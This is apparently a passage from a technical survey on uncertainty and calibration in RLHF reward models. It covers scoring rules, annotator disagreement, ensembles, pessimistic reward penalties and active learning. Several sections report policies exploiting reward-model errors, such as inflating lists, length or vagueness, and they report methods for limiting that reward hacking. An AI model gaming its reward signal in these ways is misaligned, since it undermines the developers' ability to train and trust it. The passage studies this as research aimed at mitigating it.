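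The first sum measures miscalibration. The second is small when the bins separate likely wins from likely losses, which the ECE ignores. Suppose that 90 per cent of annotators prefer A in half of the pairs, and that annotators split evenly on the rest. With every pair in both orders and unlimited labels, four models would score as follows:

| Prediction for clear pairs | Prediction for split pairs | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
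|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.095 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

The overconfident model in the last row has the worst ECE but the second-best score under both proper scoring rules, because it separates the two kinds of pair.

The model in the third row predicts the true probabilities and still has a Brier score of 0.17, because annotators disagree. A proper score can therefore rank models on the same test set, but it can't by itself separate loss due to model error from loss due to annotator disagreement. Neither the ECE nor a proper score can check how a model divides its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, since both use only one probability per pair. A prediction of 0.5 gets the same score whether it is based on 10,000 evenly split judgements or results from a lack of relevant training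 data.

### Whether the errors are where the uncertainty is

An epistemic estimate should be larger where the reward model makes larger errors. To test this, one can rank the pairs by stated uncertainty, rank them again by the size of the actual error, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks. This is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. It uses only the order, so making every error bar ten times as wide would not change it. Calculating the errors also requires the true preference probability of each pair, which cannot be determined from a single label.

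Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach a correlation of 1, because errors are partly random. Suppose half of the pairs have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the model reports these values exactly. A randomly chosen error from the second group is larger than one from the first about 70 per cent of the time, and the rank correlation is only 0.35. If the second standard deviation were 4, the correlation would be 0.60. The highest achievable correlation depends on how much the true uncertainty varies across the test set.

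### An early test with a simulated annotator

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) measured this correlation for ensembles of fine-tuned language models. Their data were human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, 92,858 of which they used for training. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each member a new, random final layer and then trained the whole network. They also used a form of bootstrapping in which, for each member, every training comparison had an even chance of counting twice or not at all.

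The predicted probabilities were well calibrated, and larger models and more data improved the calibration. The reward models agreed with the human label on only 61 to 65 per cent of test comparisons, depending on their size, so good calibration meant that their predictions had suitably low confidence.

Gleave and Irving then tested whether the ensemble could choose useful comparisons to label, a procedure called active learning. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried three selection rules:

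- **Uncertainty sampling** takes the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
- **Thompson sampling** picks a random ensemble member and takes the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward.
- **Maximum variance** takes the comparison on which the members' probabilities differ most.

Over five random seeds, none of these rules was significantly better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because it picked comparisons on which people disagree, whose labels are mostly noise. Maximum variance is meant to avoid those comparisons, but it also failed. Possible explanations are that the ensemble estimated epistemic uncertainty poorly, that the selection rule used those estimates badly, or that all comparisons were about equally informative.

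To isolate the first explanation, they replaced the annotators with an oracle, a reward model trained on the full human dataset. They sampled labels from the oracle's predicted probabilities and trained new ensembles on a subset of the comparisons. Because the aleatoric uncertainty was known exactly, they could measure each prediction's error as its KL divergence from the oracle's probability. They used the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities as the epistemic estimate.

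The rank correlation between this variance and the error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. Measured by the squared correlation, the estimate explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in error. Larger models did slightly better. Bootstrapping seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Gleave and Irving conclude that the poor estimates explain most of the failure of active learning. They suspect that ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too similar. They suggest pretraining several models or finding methods that work despite the similarity. They caution that summarisation is a narrow task, on which random selection may be hard to beat.

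The correlation of 0.36 is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect estimate would have scored. The example with two standard deviations suggests that this score could also be far below 1. But some of the correlation might not come from good epistemic estimates. A given error in the reward gap changes the probability most when the probability is near 0.5. Pairs with small gaps therefore tend to have both a larger variance across members and a larger KL divergence, even if the model is equally uncertain about every gap. The oracle also made the test easier in one respect, because anything it had learned wrongly from people counted as the truth.

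Later experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues supported the diagnosis. Pretraining separate copies of the language model reduced shared errors but did not remove them. Researchers have also developed ensembles that need less compute and ways to keep their members from becoming too similar. *RewardUQ* tests several of these methods but doesn't repeat the oracle experiment, so its results cannot show whether the newer estimates track actual errors more closely.

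### Comparing the methods on equal terms

*RewardUQ* compares ensembles of heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout in policies trained with DPO, and the Bayesian last layer. Each method produces an interval for each response, equal to its reward plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The upper bound on the probability that A beats B uses the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lower bound uses the bottom of A's and the top of B's. If A's interval runs from 0 to 2 and B's from −1 to 1, the bounds are $\sigma(3)=0.95$ and $\sigma(-1)=0.27$.

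To test the bounds, *RewardUQ* groups the upper bounds into bins and measures how far the share of wins in each bin exceeds the average bound. When every pair appears in both orders, testing the lower bounds gives the same result. Shares below the upper bound don't count as errors, so very wide intervals pass automatically. If both intervals in the example extended 10 units on either side of the reward, the bounds would be almost exactly 0 and 1, and no set of labels could violate them.

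Averaging within bins can also hide violations. Suppose a bin contains upper bounds of 0.8, and the true probability is 0.6 for half of its pairs and 1 for the rest. The average true probability is 0.8, so the measured error is zero, although half of the bounds are too low.

The ranking score that *RewardUQ* proposes gives no credit for very wide intervals. It treats a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Let $w$ be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, $c_+$ the share on which it is confident and correct, and $c_-$ the share on which it is confident and wrong. The score is

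$$\frac{c_+}{w+\alpha(1-w)}-\frac{c_-}{(1-w)+\alpha w}.$$

At $\alpha=0$, the score depends only on how often the model is confident when right and when wrong. At $\alpha=1$, it is $c_+-c_-$, which puts more weight on accuracy. *RewardUQ* uses $\alpha=0.2$ as a compromise.

Suppose a model ranks 80 per cent of pairs correctly and is confident about half of its correct predictions and a quarter of its wrong ones. Then $c_+=0.4$ and $c_-=0.05$, and the score is 0.34. If its intervals were so wide that they always overlapped, the score would be 0. If they had zero width, every prediction would count as confident and the score would be 0.40. A model that reports no uncertainty can therefore outrank an equally accurate one whose intervals carry useful information. At 90 per cent accuracy, a model with zero-width intervals would score 0.62.

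When choosing settings such as the learning rate, *RewardUQ* first excludes any that produce a model with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, which should remove many models with intervals that are too narrow. It chooses these settings on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons. It then also trains models on about 77,000 comparisons collected for the Skywork reward models and about 273,000 collected for Tulu 3, an open language model. The final tests all use RewardBench.

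The reward models start either from general-purpose Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork reward models built on Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion. Compute requirements limited the LoRA ensembles and dropout to models of up to 4 billion parameters.

No method consistently had the highest ranking score. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The network's size and starting point mattered more than the method. The Bayesian layer and the ensemble of heads, which freeze the language model, gained a lot from starting with a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which can adapt the network's internal representation. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes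 to overconfidence.

The methods were similarly well calibrated, usually with an ECE below 0.10 and a bound error below 0.04. The exception was the ensemble of heads on the largest general-purpose model, where bound error rose sharply. Small models made many predictions close to 0.5, which keeps the ECE low even when a model is poor at predicting which response is better.

Starting from a reward model helps partly because the model has already learned from more preference data. The Skywork models had been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, roughly 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. They ranked more pairs correctly, which raises the ranking score even if the uncertainty estimates are no better. The order of the methods may also depend on the different multipliers that set the width of their intervals, since the width affects which predictions count as confident.

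*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from everything else that affects policy training. Its scores therefore don't show which method would best prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. The paper also compares predictions with one binary label per pair of responses. A prediction of 0.7 can only express the model's doubt about which response is better if the label records an undisputed winner, but it may accurately describe the population if the label records one person's taste.

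### Majority labels and individual votes

Which of two reward models looks better calibrated can depend on whether their predictions are compared with majority labels or individual votes. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer A in every pair, and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. A then wins every comparison, so a model that predicts a 0.70 probability of A winning has an error of 0.30, and one that predicts 0.99 has an error of 0.01. Against the individual votes, the errors are 0 and 0.29.

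Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, study how annotator disagreement affects temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfident classifiers. In a reward model, temperature scaling would mean dividing every reward gap by the same number $T$, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out labels. In a simulation, annotators split 70 to 30 on one of three groups of items. Fitting $T$ to majority labels reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) measured against those labels from 3.3 to 1.1 per cent, but raised the ECE measured against individual labels from 6.3 to 9.6 per cent, which a test using only majority labels would have missed.

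They found the same problem in classifiers for images with about 51 annotations each, and for the ChaosNLI sentence pairs with 100 each. The figures are the ECE against individual annotators' labels, in per cent:

| Labels used to fit the temperature | Images (ResNet-50) | ChaosNLI (RoBERTa-Large) | ChaosNLI (DeBERTa-v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no correction | 4.97 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Majority label | 4.29 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
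| One random annotation per item | 1.45 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| All annotations | 1.51 | 3.22 | 3.45 |

On ChaosNLI, more flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did no better than a single temperature, so the main problem was using majority labels as the target. Fitting to one random annotation per item worked about as well as fitting to the full set, because a random annotation matches the annotators' vote shares on average. Most preference pairs have a single label, and if the annotators are a fair sample of the population, those labels are already suitable for fitting a temperature. Developers lose this advantage when they replace votes with majorities or remove contested pairs, as the HelpSteer2 team did.

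Dividing all reward gaps by a single temperature leaves their order unchanged, so it does not help identify which pairs people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues found that the size of the gap in Bradley–Terry models separated contested pairs from agreed ones no better than guessing, and temperature scaling would not improve that result. Tao and colleagues cite Baan and colleagues (2022), who argue that the ECE is not well defined when annotators disagree, because there is no single correct label. Using a randomly drawn annotator's vote as the label gives the ECE a clear meaning, but the ECE still averages over all the items in a bin, so Tao and colleagues also report proper scores.

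*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about models that grade the severity of cyberbullying. Five annotators rated each of the 9,553 comments in the main dataset, and all five agreed on the severity of only 4.1 per cent. Models with similar accuracy on majority labels differed greatly in how well they matched the distribution of annotators' votes. On three datasets, adjusting an existing model's probabilities captured most of the possible improvement, and retraining on the full vote distributions added only a little.

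They also used a dataset that recorded each annotator's gender. Models that predicted the distribution of votes matched both men's and women's judgements better than models that predicted the majority label, but the difference in performance between the two groups remained. A model with one output per comment cannot give different answers for different groups, and neither could a reward model that was given no information about the reader.

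### Judges that state a probability

Developers increasingly use language models (autoraters) in place of human judges. Autoraters usually just name a winner, which hides how divided people would be. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train autoraters to write down the probability that response B is better.

Li and colleagues compare two ways of using 50,000 labels. The first collects ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts and uses supervised fine-tuning to train the autorater to output the share of votes for B. The second collects one vote on each of 50,000 prompts and uses reinforcement learning. If the autorater outputs $p$ and the vote is $y$ (1 for B, 0 for A), the reward is $1-(p-y)^2$, or 1 minus the Brier score. The average reward is highest when $p$ equals the share of voters who prefer B, so the autorater can learn the right probabilities without being given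 them as targets. Li and colleagues also tried a reward based on the log loss.

The votes in training and in the main test came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair while playing randomly chosen personas. On 1,000 test prompts with ten such votes each, two fine-tuned models gave these results:

| Method | Squared error, Gemma-2-9B | ECE, Gemma-2-9B | Squared error, Qwen-2.5-7B | ECE, Qwen-2.5-7B |
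|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability, no training | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Temperature scaling of the model's own probabilities | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

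Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward came closest to the vote shares. For Gemma, however, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE, even though it fits only one number. The best squared error, 0.076, is still large. Subtracting the most that random variation in ten votes could contribute still leaves a typical error of about 0.23 in the stated probability.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning to the greater variety of prompts. This is plausible because a network can pool single votes on similar pairs. But the groups differed in both training method and data, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

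An autorater processes both responses together, so its answer can depend on which comes first. When prompted for a probability, Qwen favoured the same response in both orders 50 per cent of the time without training and 90 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning with the Brier reward. A reward model that scores each response separately avoids this problem, because swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the reward gap.

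The evidence on human preferences is more limited. On PandaLM, a test set of about 1,000 comparisons with three human annotators each, the Gemma model trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4. Agreement with the majority doesn't test whether a model's predicted probabilities match the distribution of people's votes. The votes of one language model in different personas may also be more or less varied than those of real people.

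*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Halpern and colleagues (2025), who train an ensemble of reward models to match the distribution of annotators. If 60 per cent of people prefer A, about 60 per cent of the models should too. The ensemble's spread is supposed to represent disagreement between people, so it would be a mistake to read it as epistemic uncertainty. More data should make the spread more accurate, but not necessarily smaller.

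### Calibration and accuracy

Thies and colleagues also test whether accurate reward models are well calibrated, using RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the best of four responses. They convert the four rewards into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options and gives response $i$ the probability $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$ of being best. Models with a lower ECE tended to be more accurate, but the rankings by ECE and by accuracy did not match perfectly. The relationship was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest in those for mathematics and following precise instructions.

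The relationship between accuracy and calibration is partly arithmetical. If a model's reward gaps are so large that it always gives its first choice a probability near 1, its ECE is roughly its error rate, so the more accurate of two such models is also better calibrated. The scale of the rewards also affects the ECE but not the accuracy. A fair comparison would first fit a temperature for each model on separate data, so that any remaining differences in calibration are less likely to come from an arbitrary choice of scale.

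A model can also be calibrated on pairs of responses but not on larger groups. In an example from Thies and colleagues, all six orders of three responses are equally common. A model gives two opposite orders a probability of one third each and the other four a probability of one twelfth each. It correctly predicts 0.5 for every pair, but it gives the response in the middle of those two orders a one-in-six chance of being best, instead of the true one in three. A pairwise test would miss this error, which would matter to someone using the model to predict which of several responses people will like most.

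### The test data a sound evaluation needs

With several annotators per pair, one can separate a reward model's errors from disagreement between people, and two may be enough. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that A wins, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the votes of two randomly chosen people, each 1 for A and 0 for B. If a share $q$ of the population prefer A, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y_1)(p-y_2)\big]=(p-q)^2.$$

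The average of the product on the left over many pairs estimates the squared error of the predicted probabilities, excluding the noise in the votes. In the earlier example of clear and split pairs, a model that always predicts 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its average product would be 0.04. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of that average would be about 0.007, so the test would easily detect the problem. Judging the prediction for a particular pair, or reliably ranking pairs by how much people disagree, would require more votes per pair.

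Some of the annotators should also rejudge the same pairs after a delay, with new pairs mixed in to make their first answers harder to remember. Half the rate at which they contradict themselves estimates the within-person part of the variance. If 20 per cent of 200 repeated judgements changed, this estimate would have a standard error of about 0.014. That is precise enough to test whether, at least on average, a model's aleatoric estimate reflects unreliable judgements or stable differences in taste.

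The test set should also include prompts and responses unlike those in the training data, with results reported separately for each kind. Gleave and Irving included 2,284 comparisons of news summaries for this purpose, but their reward models were about as accurate on these as on Reddit posts, so the shift was probably mild. A harder test would include subjects and languages missing from the training data, and responses from a policy already trained against the reward model.

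A developer could test the epistemic estimate most directly by withholding a subject such as tax law from training, recording the model's uncertainty about it, and then adding labelled comparisons on that subject in stages. The epistemic estimate should fall as the model's errors fall, while the aleatoric estimate should approach the disagreement measured among annotators. If the epistemic estimate stayed high after thousands of labels had made the predictions accurate, it would be measuring something other than the model's lack of knowledge.

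## Using reward uncertainty in policy training and data collection

In policy training, developers can be pessimistic and lower the reward where the reward model's estimated uncertainty is high, so that the policy avoids responses whose high scores may be mistakes. In data collection, they can instead seek out these uncertain responses, because labeling them improves the reward model the most.

### Turning a distribution of rewards into one number

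Suppose an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer gives a distribution $p$ for the reward of a response. Policy training needs a single number. Hahami and colleagues derive one by imagining an adversary who replaces $p$ with another distribution $q$ to make the average reward as low as possible, but who must pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two:

$$\tilde r=\min_q\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\,\big\}.$$

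To find the minimum, let $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$. Writing out the divergence between $q$ and $q^*$ gives, for every $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)-\beta\log C.$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the divergence on the right is zero when $q=q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

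Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had already tested three rules for combining an ensemble's scores, namely the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from this formula. Expanding the logarithm in powers of $1/\beta$ gives

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\dots,$$

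where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the reward and $\kappa_3$ measures its skew. When $\beta$ is very large, only the mean is left. When $\beta$ is very small, the lowest score dominates the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. If the distribution is Gaussian, every term after the second is zero, which leaves the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

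If eight members of a ten-member ensemble give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −1, the mean reward is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.6 |
| 0.05 | −0.92 | −14.6 |

At $\beta=1$ the adversary raises the weight of the two dissenters from 20 to 83 per cent. The exact value can never fall below −1, the lowest score. The Gaussian approximation falls below −1 once $\beta$ is less than a third, because it assumes a lower tail that the ensemble doesn't have. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, since five members are far too few to estimate skew. But five members also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a relative error of about 71 per cent, and the formula greatly magnifies that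 error when $\beta$ is small.

The adversary is an optional assumption. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which gives the same ensemble 1.79 at $\beta=1$. A developer who trusts $p$ and wants the best result on average should use the mean, because the objective of policy training is linear in the reward. Pessimism can be justified if a bad response does more harm than an equally surprising good one does good, or if $p$ is wrong, especially for the responses that score highest. In the earlier example of 100 equally good responses, someone who knew how little the responses differed would have pulled all the scores towards their average. An ensemble's mean doesn't include this correction, so the top score is too high, and a penalty can partly make up for it.

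### A penalty depends on the unit of reward

Let response A have mean reward 2 and standard deviation 1, and let response B have mean reward 1.2 and no uncertainty. With the variance penalty at $\beta=1$, A gets $2-\tfrac12=1.5$ and ranks above B, which gets 1.2. Tripling every mean and standard deviation leaves A at $6-\tfrac92=1.5$ but raises B to 3.6, which reverses the ranking.

Under the Thurstone model with a noise scale for each response, tripling every mean reward and noise scale changes no preference probability, so comparisons alone cannot determine the correct scale. In this example, scaling by any factor above 1.6 reverses the ranking. Multiplying $\beta$ by the same factor would prevent the reversal, but a developer who doesn't know the factor can't do that. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is safer, because the standard deviation scales with the mean. PURM's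 overlap measure also avoids the problem, but it depends heavily on the mean.

This problem can also affect ordinary ensembles. When most labels are unanimous, the members' reward gaps between responses grow with training time, so an ensemble trained for longer could need a different penalty on the same data. Fitting a temperature to individual held-out votes before setting the penalty would at least express the rewards in units of annotators' noise.

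Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity, though they say the two have different roles and need not be equal. In one set of policy-training runs, Coste and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$, and they found that a KL coefficient of 0.01 worked well. Setting $\beta$ to 0.01 in the rule $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ would instead give $\lambda=50$. Hahami and colleagues report no policy-training results with this default, so it is still a proposal.

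### Which uncertainty to penalise

The formula can be used with any variance, but the choice affects what the policy learns. Suppose a blunt answer has an average value of 2 to its readers, with a standard deviation of 2 between readers, and a bland answer has a value of 1 to every reader. Four readers have rated the blunt answer. The aleatoric variance is 4, while the epistemic variance, which is the variance of the estimated mean, is $4/4=1$. At $\beta=1$, the aleatoric penalty reduces the blunt answer's value to 0, so the policy favors the bland answer. The epistemic penalty reduces it only to 1.5, so the policy still favors the blunt answer. After 400 ratings, the epistemic penalty is close to zero, while the aleatoric penalty is unchanged.

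The argument for penalising aleatoric variance is that one policy serves everyone, and if an answer delights most people but badly harms a few, its average score may hide harm that developers care about. The best supporting example is Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test, where scoring responses by a low percentile roughly halved the share of prompts on which their model scored the harmful response higher. Such a penalty can also favour asking which Mercury the user means over guessing, if annotators all find the question moderately useful.

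But much of the variance in judgements does not harm users. A tired annotator's misclick makes a good answer look divisive without making it any worse for the reader. Where people do differ in taste, a policy that avoids every answer they disagree on gives each of them something second-rate, when it could often adapt to the reader instead. A developer who wants to penalise variance should therefore first remove the part that comes from people contradicting themselves, which requires repeated judgements from the same people.

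An epistemic penalty guards against error and shrinks as evidence comes in. However, a correct answer about Icelandic tax law may score below a familiar refusal because the training data contain nothing like it. The penalty also does nothing about errors that all members of an ensemble share. It still seems a better default than an aleatoric penalty, because it targets the mistakes that policy training exploits. Using an aleatoric penalty is a decision about how to treat people who disagree, and developers should make that decision openly.

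*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward both when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees and when annotators do. The method assumes that the expected error in the reward has an upper limit that rises with each kind of disagreement. This is plausible for the ensemble but much less so for the annotators, who may share a misconception or disagree about taste. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with three synthetic annotators, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work with people judging text.

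Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its reward, so the penalty for making a response more probable grows with its uncertainty. In a toy problem with three options and known variances, a policy trained without the variances did worse than choosing at random in 39 per cent of 1,000 simulations, compared with 0.15 per cent for a policy trained with them. They then trained 80 policies with the method and 80 without for each combination of language model and reward source. The true rewards of the policies trained with the method varied significantly less.

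A simpler explanation for the language-model result is that the penalty was stronger overall. The ordinary runs weight the KL term by 1, while the new method weights it by the variance across ten reward heads, which averaged more than 4 on RewardBench. If the variances were similar in training, the new policies stayed closer to the reference model everywhere, which would make their results more alike even if the variances carried no information. The natural control would be ordinary runs with a KL coefficient equal to the average variance.

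### Ensembles against over-optimisation

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of pessimistic ensembles in RLHF. They used a seven-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, in place of human annotators to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels with different seeds, and used the large model to score the policies trained with the smaller ones.

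In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, using an ensemble instead of a single reward model raised the final true reward by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy labels, though the abstract reports a maximum of 70 per cent. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually fell when responses were selected by the ensemble's mean, but not when they were selected by its minimum or with the variance penalty.

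The ensembles worked less well with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse. The ensemble's variance on the policy's responses helps explain this. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean reward, but only about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. Training on the mean moved the policy towards responses that some members overrated, and the penalty mostly prevented this. Four or five members did better than three, and the exact value of $\lambda$ mattered little.

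These results are favourable partly because of how the experiment was set up. The small reward models only had to recover another network's judgements, and the label errors were independent of the text, so all five models had no systematic human bias to learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For summaries of Reddit posts, they selected the best of several candidates and used a larger reward model to compare it with an ordinary output of the untrained policy. The selected summary won 85.3 per cent of comparisons when a single reward model chose it, 87.3 per cent when the choice was made by an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90 per cent when the ensemble members were also pretrained separately. The rule for combining scores mattered less than whether the members were pretrained separately. Taking the mean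 was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

In reinforcement learning, the policies still learned to produce responses that every ensemble member overrated. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data, but about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed their numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims to get wrong. Penalizing disagreement could not have helped much here, because the ensemble members agreed.

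Evaluations with the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, showed less reward hacking than evaluations with PaLM-2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. A developer who checks a policy with a reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble may therefore miss the same errors that the ensemble missed.

Another objection to ensembles is the amount of compute they require. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) instead uses an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to an existing reward model.

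### Asking a stronger judge

Pessimism makes the policy avoid responses whose reward is uncertain, without finding out whether they are good. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send the pairs the reward model is uncertain about to a language model that reasons before it answers. Such judges can be far more accurate on difficult pairs. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices small changes in content despite differences in style, a leading Skywork reward model got 46.6 per cent of pairs right, which is worse than random guessing, while DeepSeek-R1 got 78.9 per cent. But reasoning about every pair would slow policy training too much.

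Their reward model takes both responses as input and predicts only the difference in reward, $g$, so there is no arbitrary offset for each prompt. A Bayesian last layer supplies a variance $v$ that grows with distance from the training data, and the model divides $g$ by $u=\sqrt{1+\lambda v}$, where $\lambda$ is now a scaling factor. For example, with $g=2$ and $\lambda v=3$, the difference falls from 2 to 1 and the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.73. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, the judge decides the pair instead. Policy training can use differences alone, because a response's advantage over the rest of its group is the average difference between its reward and each of theirs.

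Xu and colleagues use $u$ to decide which pairs to send to a judge, and ignore how close the reward model's prediction is to one half. They argue that a judge can help where the reward model lacks knowledge but may add little where people inherently differ. Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge names a winner almost as often on contested pairs as on agreed ones, so sending it contested pairs could replace a prediction of 0.5 that correctly reflects disagreement with a confident verdict.

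Accuracy on two benchmarks fell steadily as $u$ rose. With the same number of calls to the judge, routing by uncertainty improved benchmark accuracy and the final policies more than random routing did. This is good evidence that $u$ contains useful information, but random routing is a weak baseline. Comparing against routing the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps would test the argument about aleatoric uncertainty more directly.

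### How much optimisation the data can support

Another response to uncertain rewards is to stop optimising earlier. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In its model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\tau$, and a share $a$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL divergence $D$ of the reference model can raise the average true reward by at most

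$$\tau\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\log(1+2aM)\}}.$$

With $M=300{,}000$ and $a=0.01$, the logarithm is 8.7, so moving the policy further than 8.7 units of KL divergence cannot raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit to 11 but the ceiling by only 12 per cent.

Preference noise does not change the ceiling, because the proof depends only on how many responses appear in the data. Noise does affect how closely a policy can approach the ceiling and how many comparisons are needed to see the trend. To test this, the paper's experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and much smaller models to approximate it. The best achievable gain followed the square root of $\log M$ closely with clean labels ($R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99) and slightly less closely with Bradley–Terry noise (about 0.95 to 0.96). For the smallest model with noisy labels, plain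 $\log M$ fitted equally well.

These results come from favourable conditions. The noise was independent and followed the assumed model, whereas a bias shared by annotators would limit the policy no matter how many comparisons they made. The experiments also used the true reward to find the best stopping point, which developers cannot do. Still, more data of the same kind brings slow improvement, which is a reason to choose comparisons carefully. The bound assumes that all pairs are chosen before any are labelled, so it does not rule out faster improvement from using earlier labels to choose later pairs.

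### Choosing which pairs to label

Uncertainty sampling is an active-learning rule that picks pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5. It does not distinguish pairs on which annotators are evenly split from pairs on topics the model has seen little data about, such as Icelandic tax law. If the data contain many contested pairs, most of the labeling budget is spent confirming that people disagree. Gleave and Irving suspected this was why uncertainty sampling did no better than random selection.

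The Bayesian last layer suggests a better criterion. The determinant of its Hessian $H$ measures how precisely the data fix all the weights together, and one more comparison multiplies it by

$$1+w\,d^\top H^{-1}d,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two representations, $d^\top H^{-1}d$ is the variance of the reward gap and $w$ is the predicted probability times one minus itself. Choosing the pair with the largest product is known in statistics as D-optimal design.

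| Pair | Predicted probability | Standard deviation of the gap | $w$ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split, 10,000 labels | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Icelandic tax law | 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Unfamiliar, but one response looks much better | 0.98 | 3 | 0.18 |

A prediction near 0.5 is therefore not a fault in itself. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels on such pairs are the most informative if the reward gap is still uncertain. The first pair also scores near zero under other epistemic criteria, such as mutual information or the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities.

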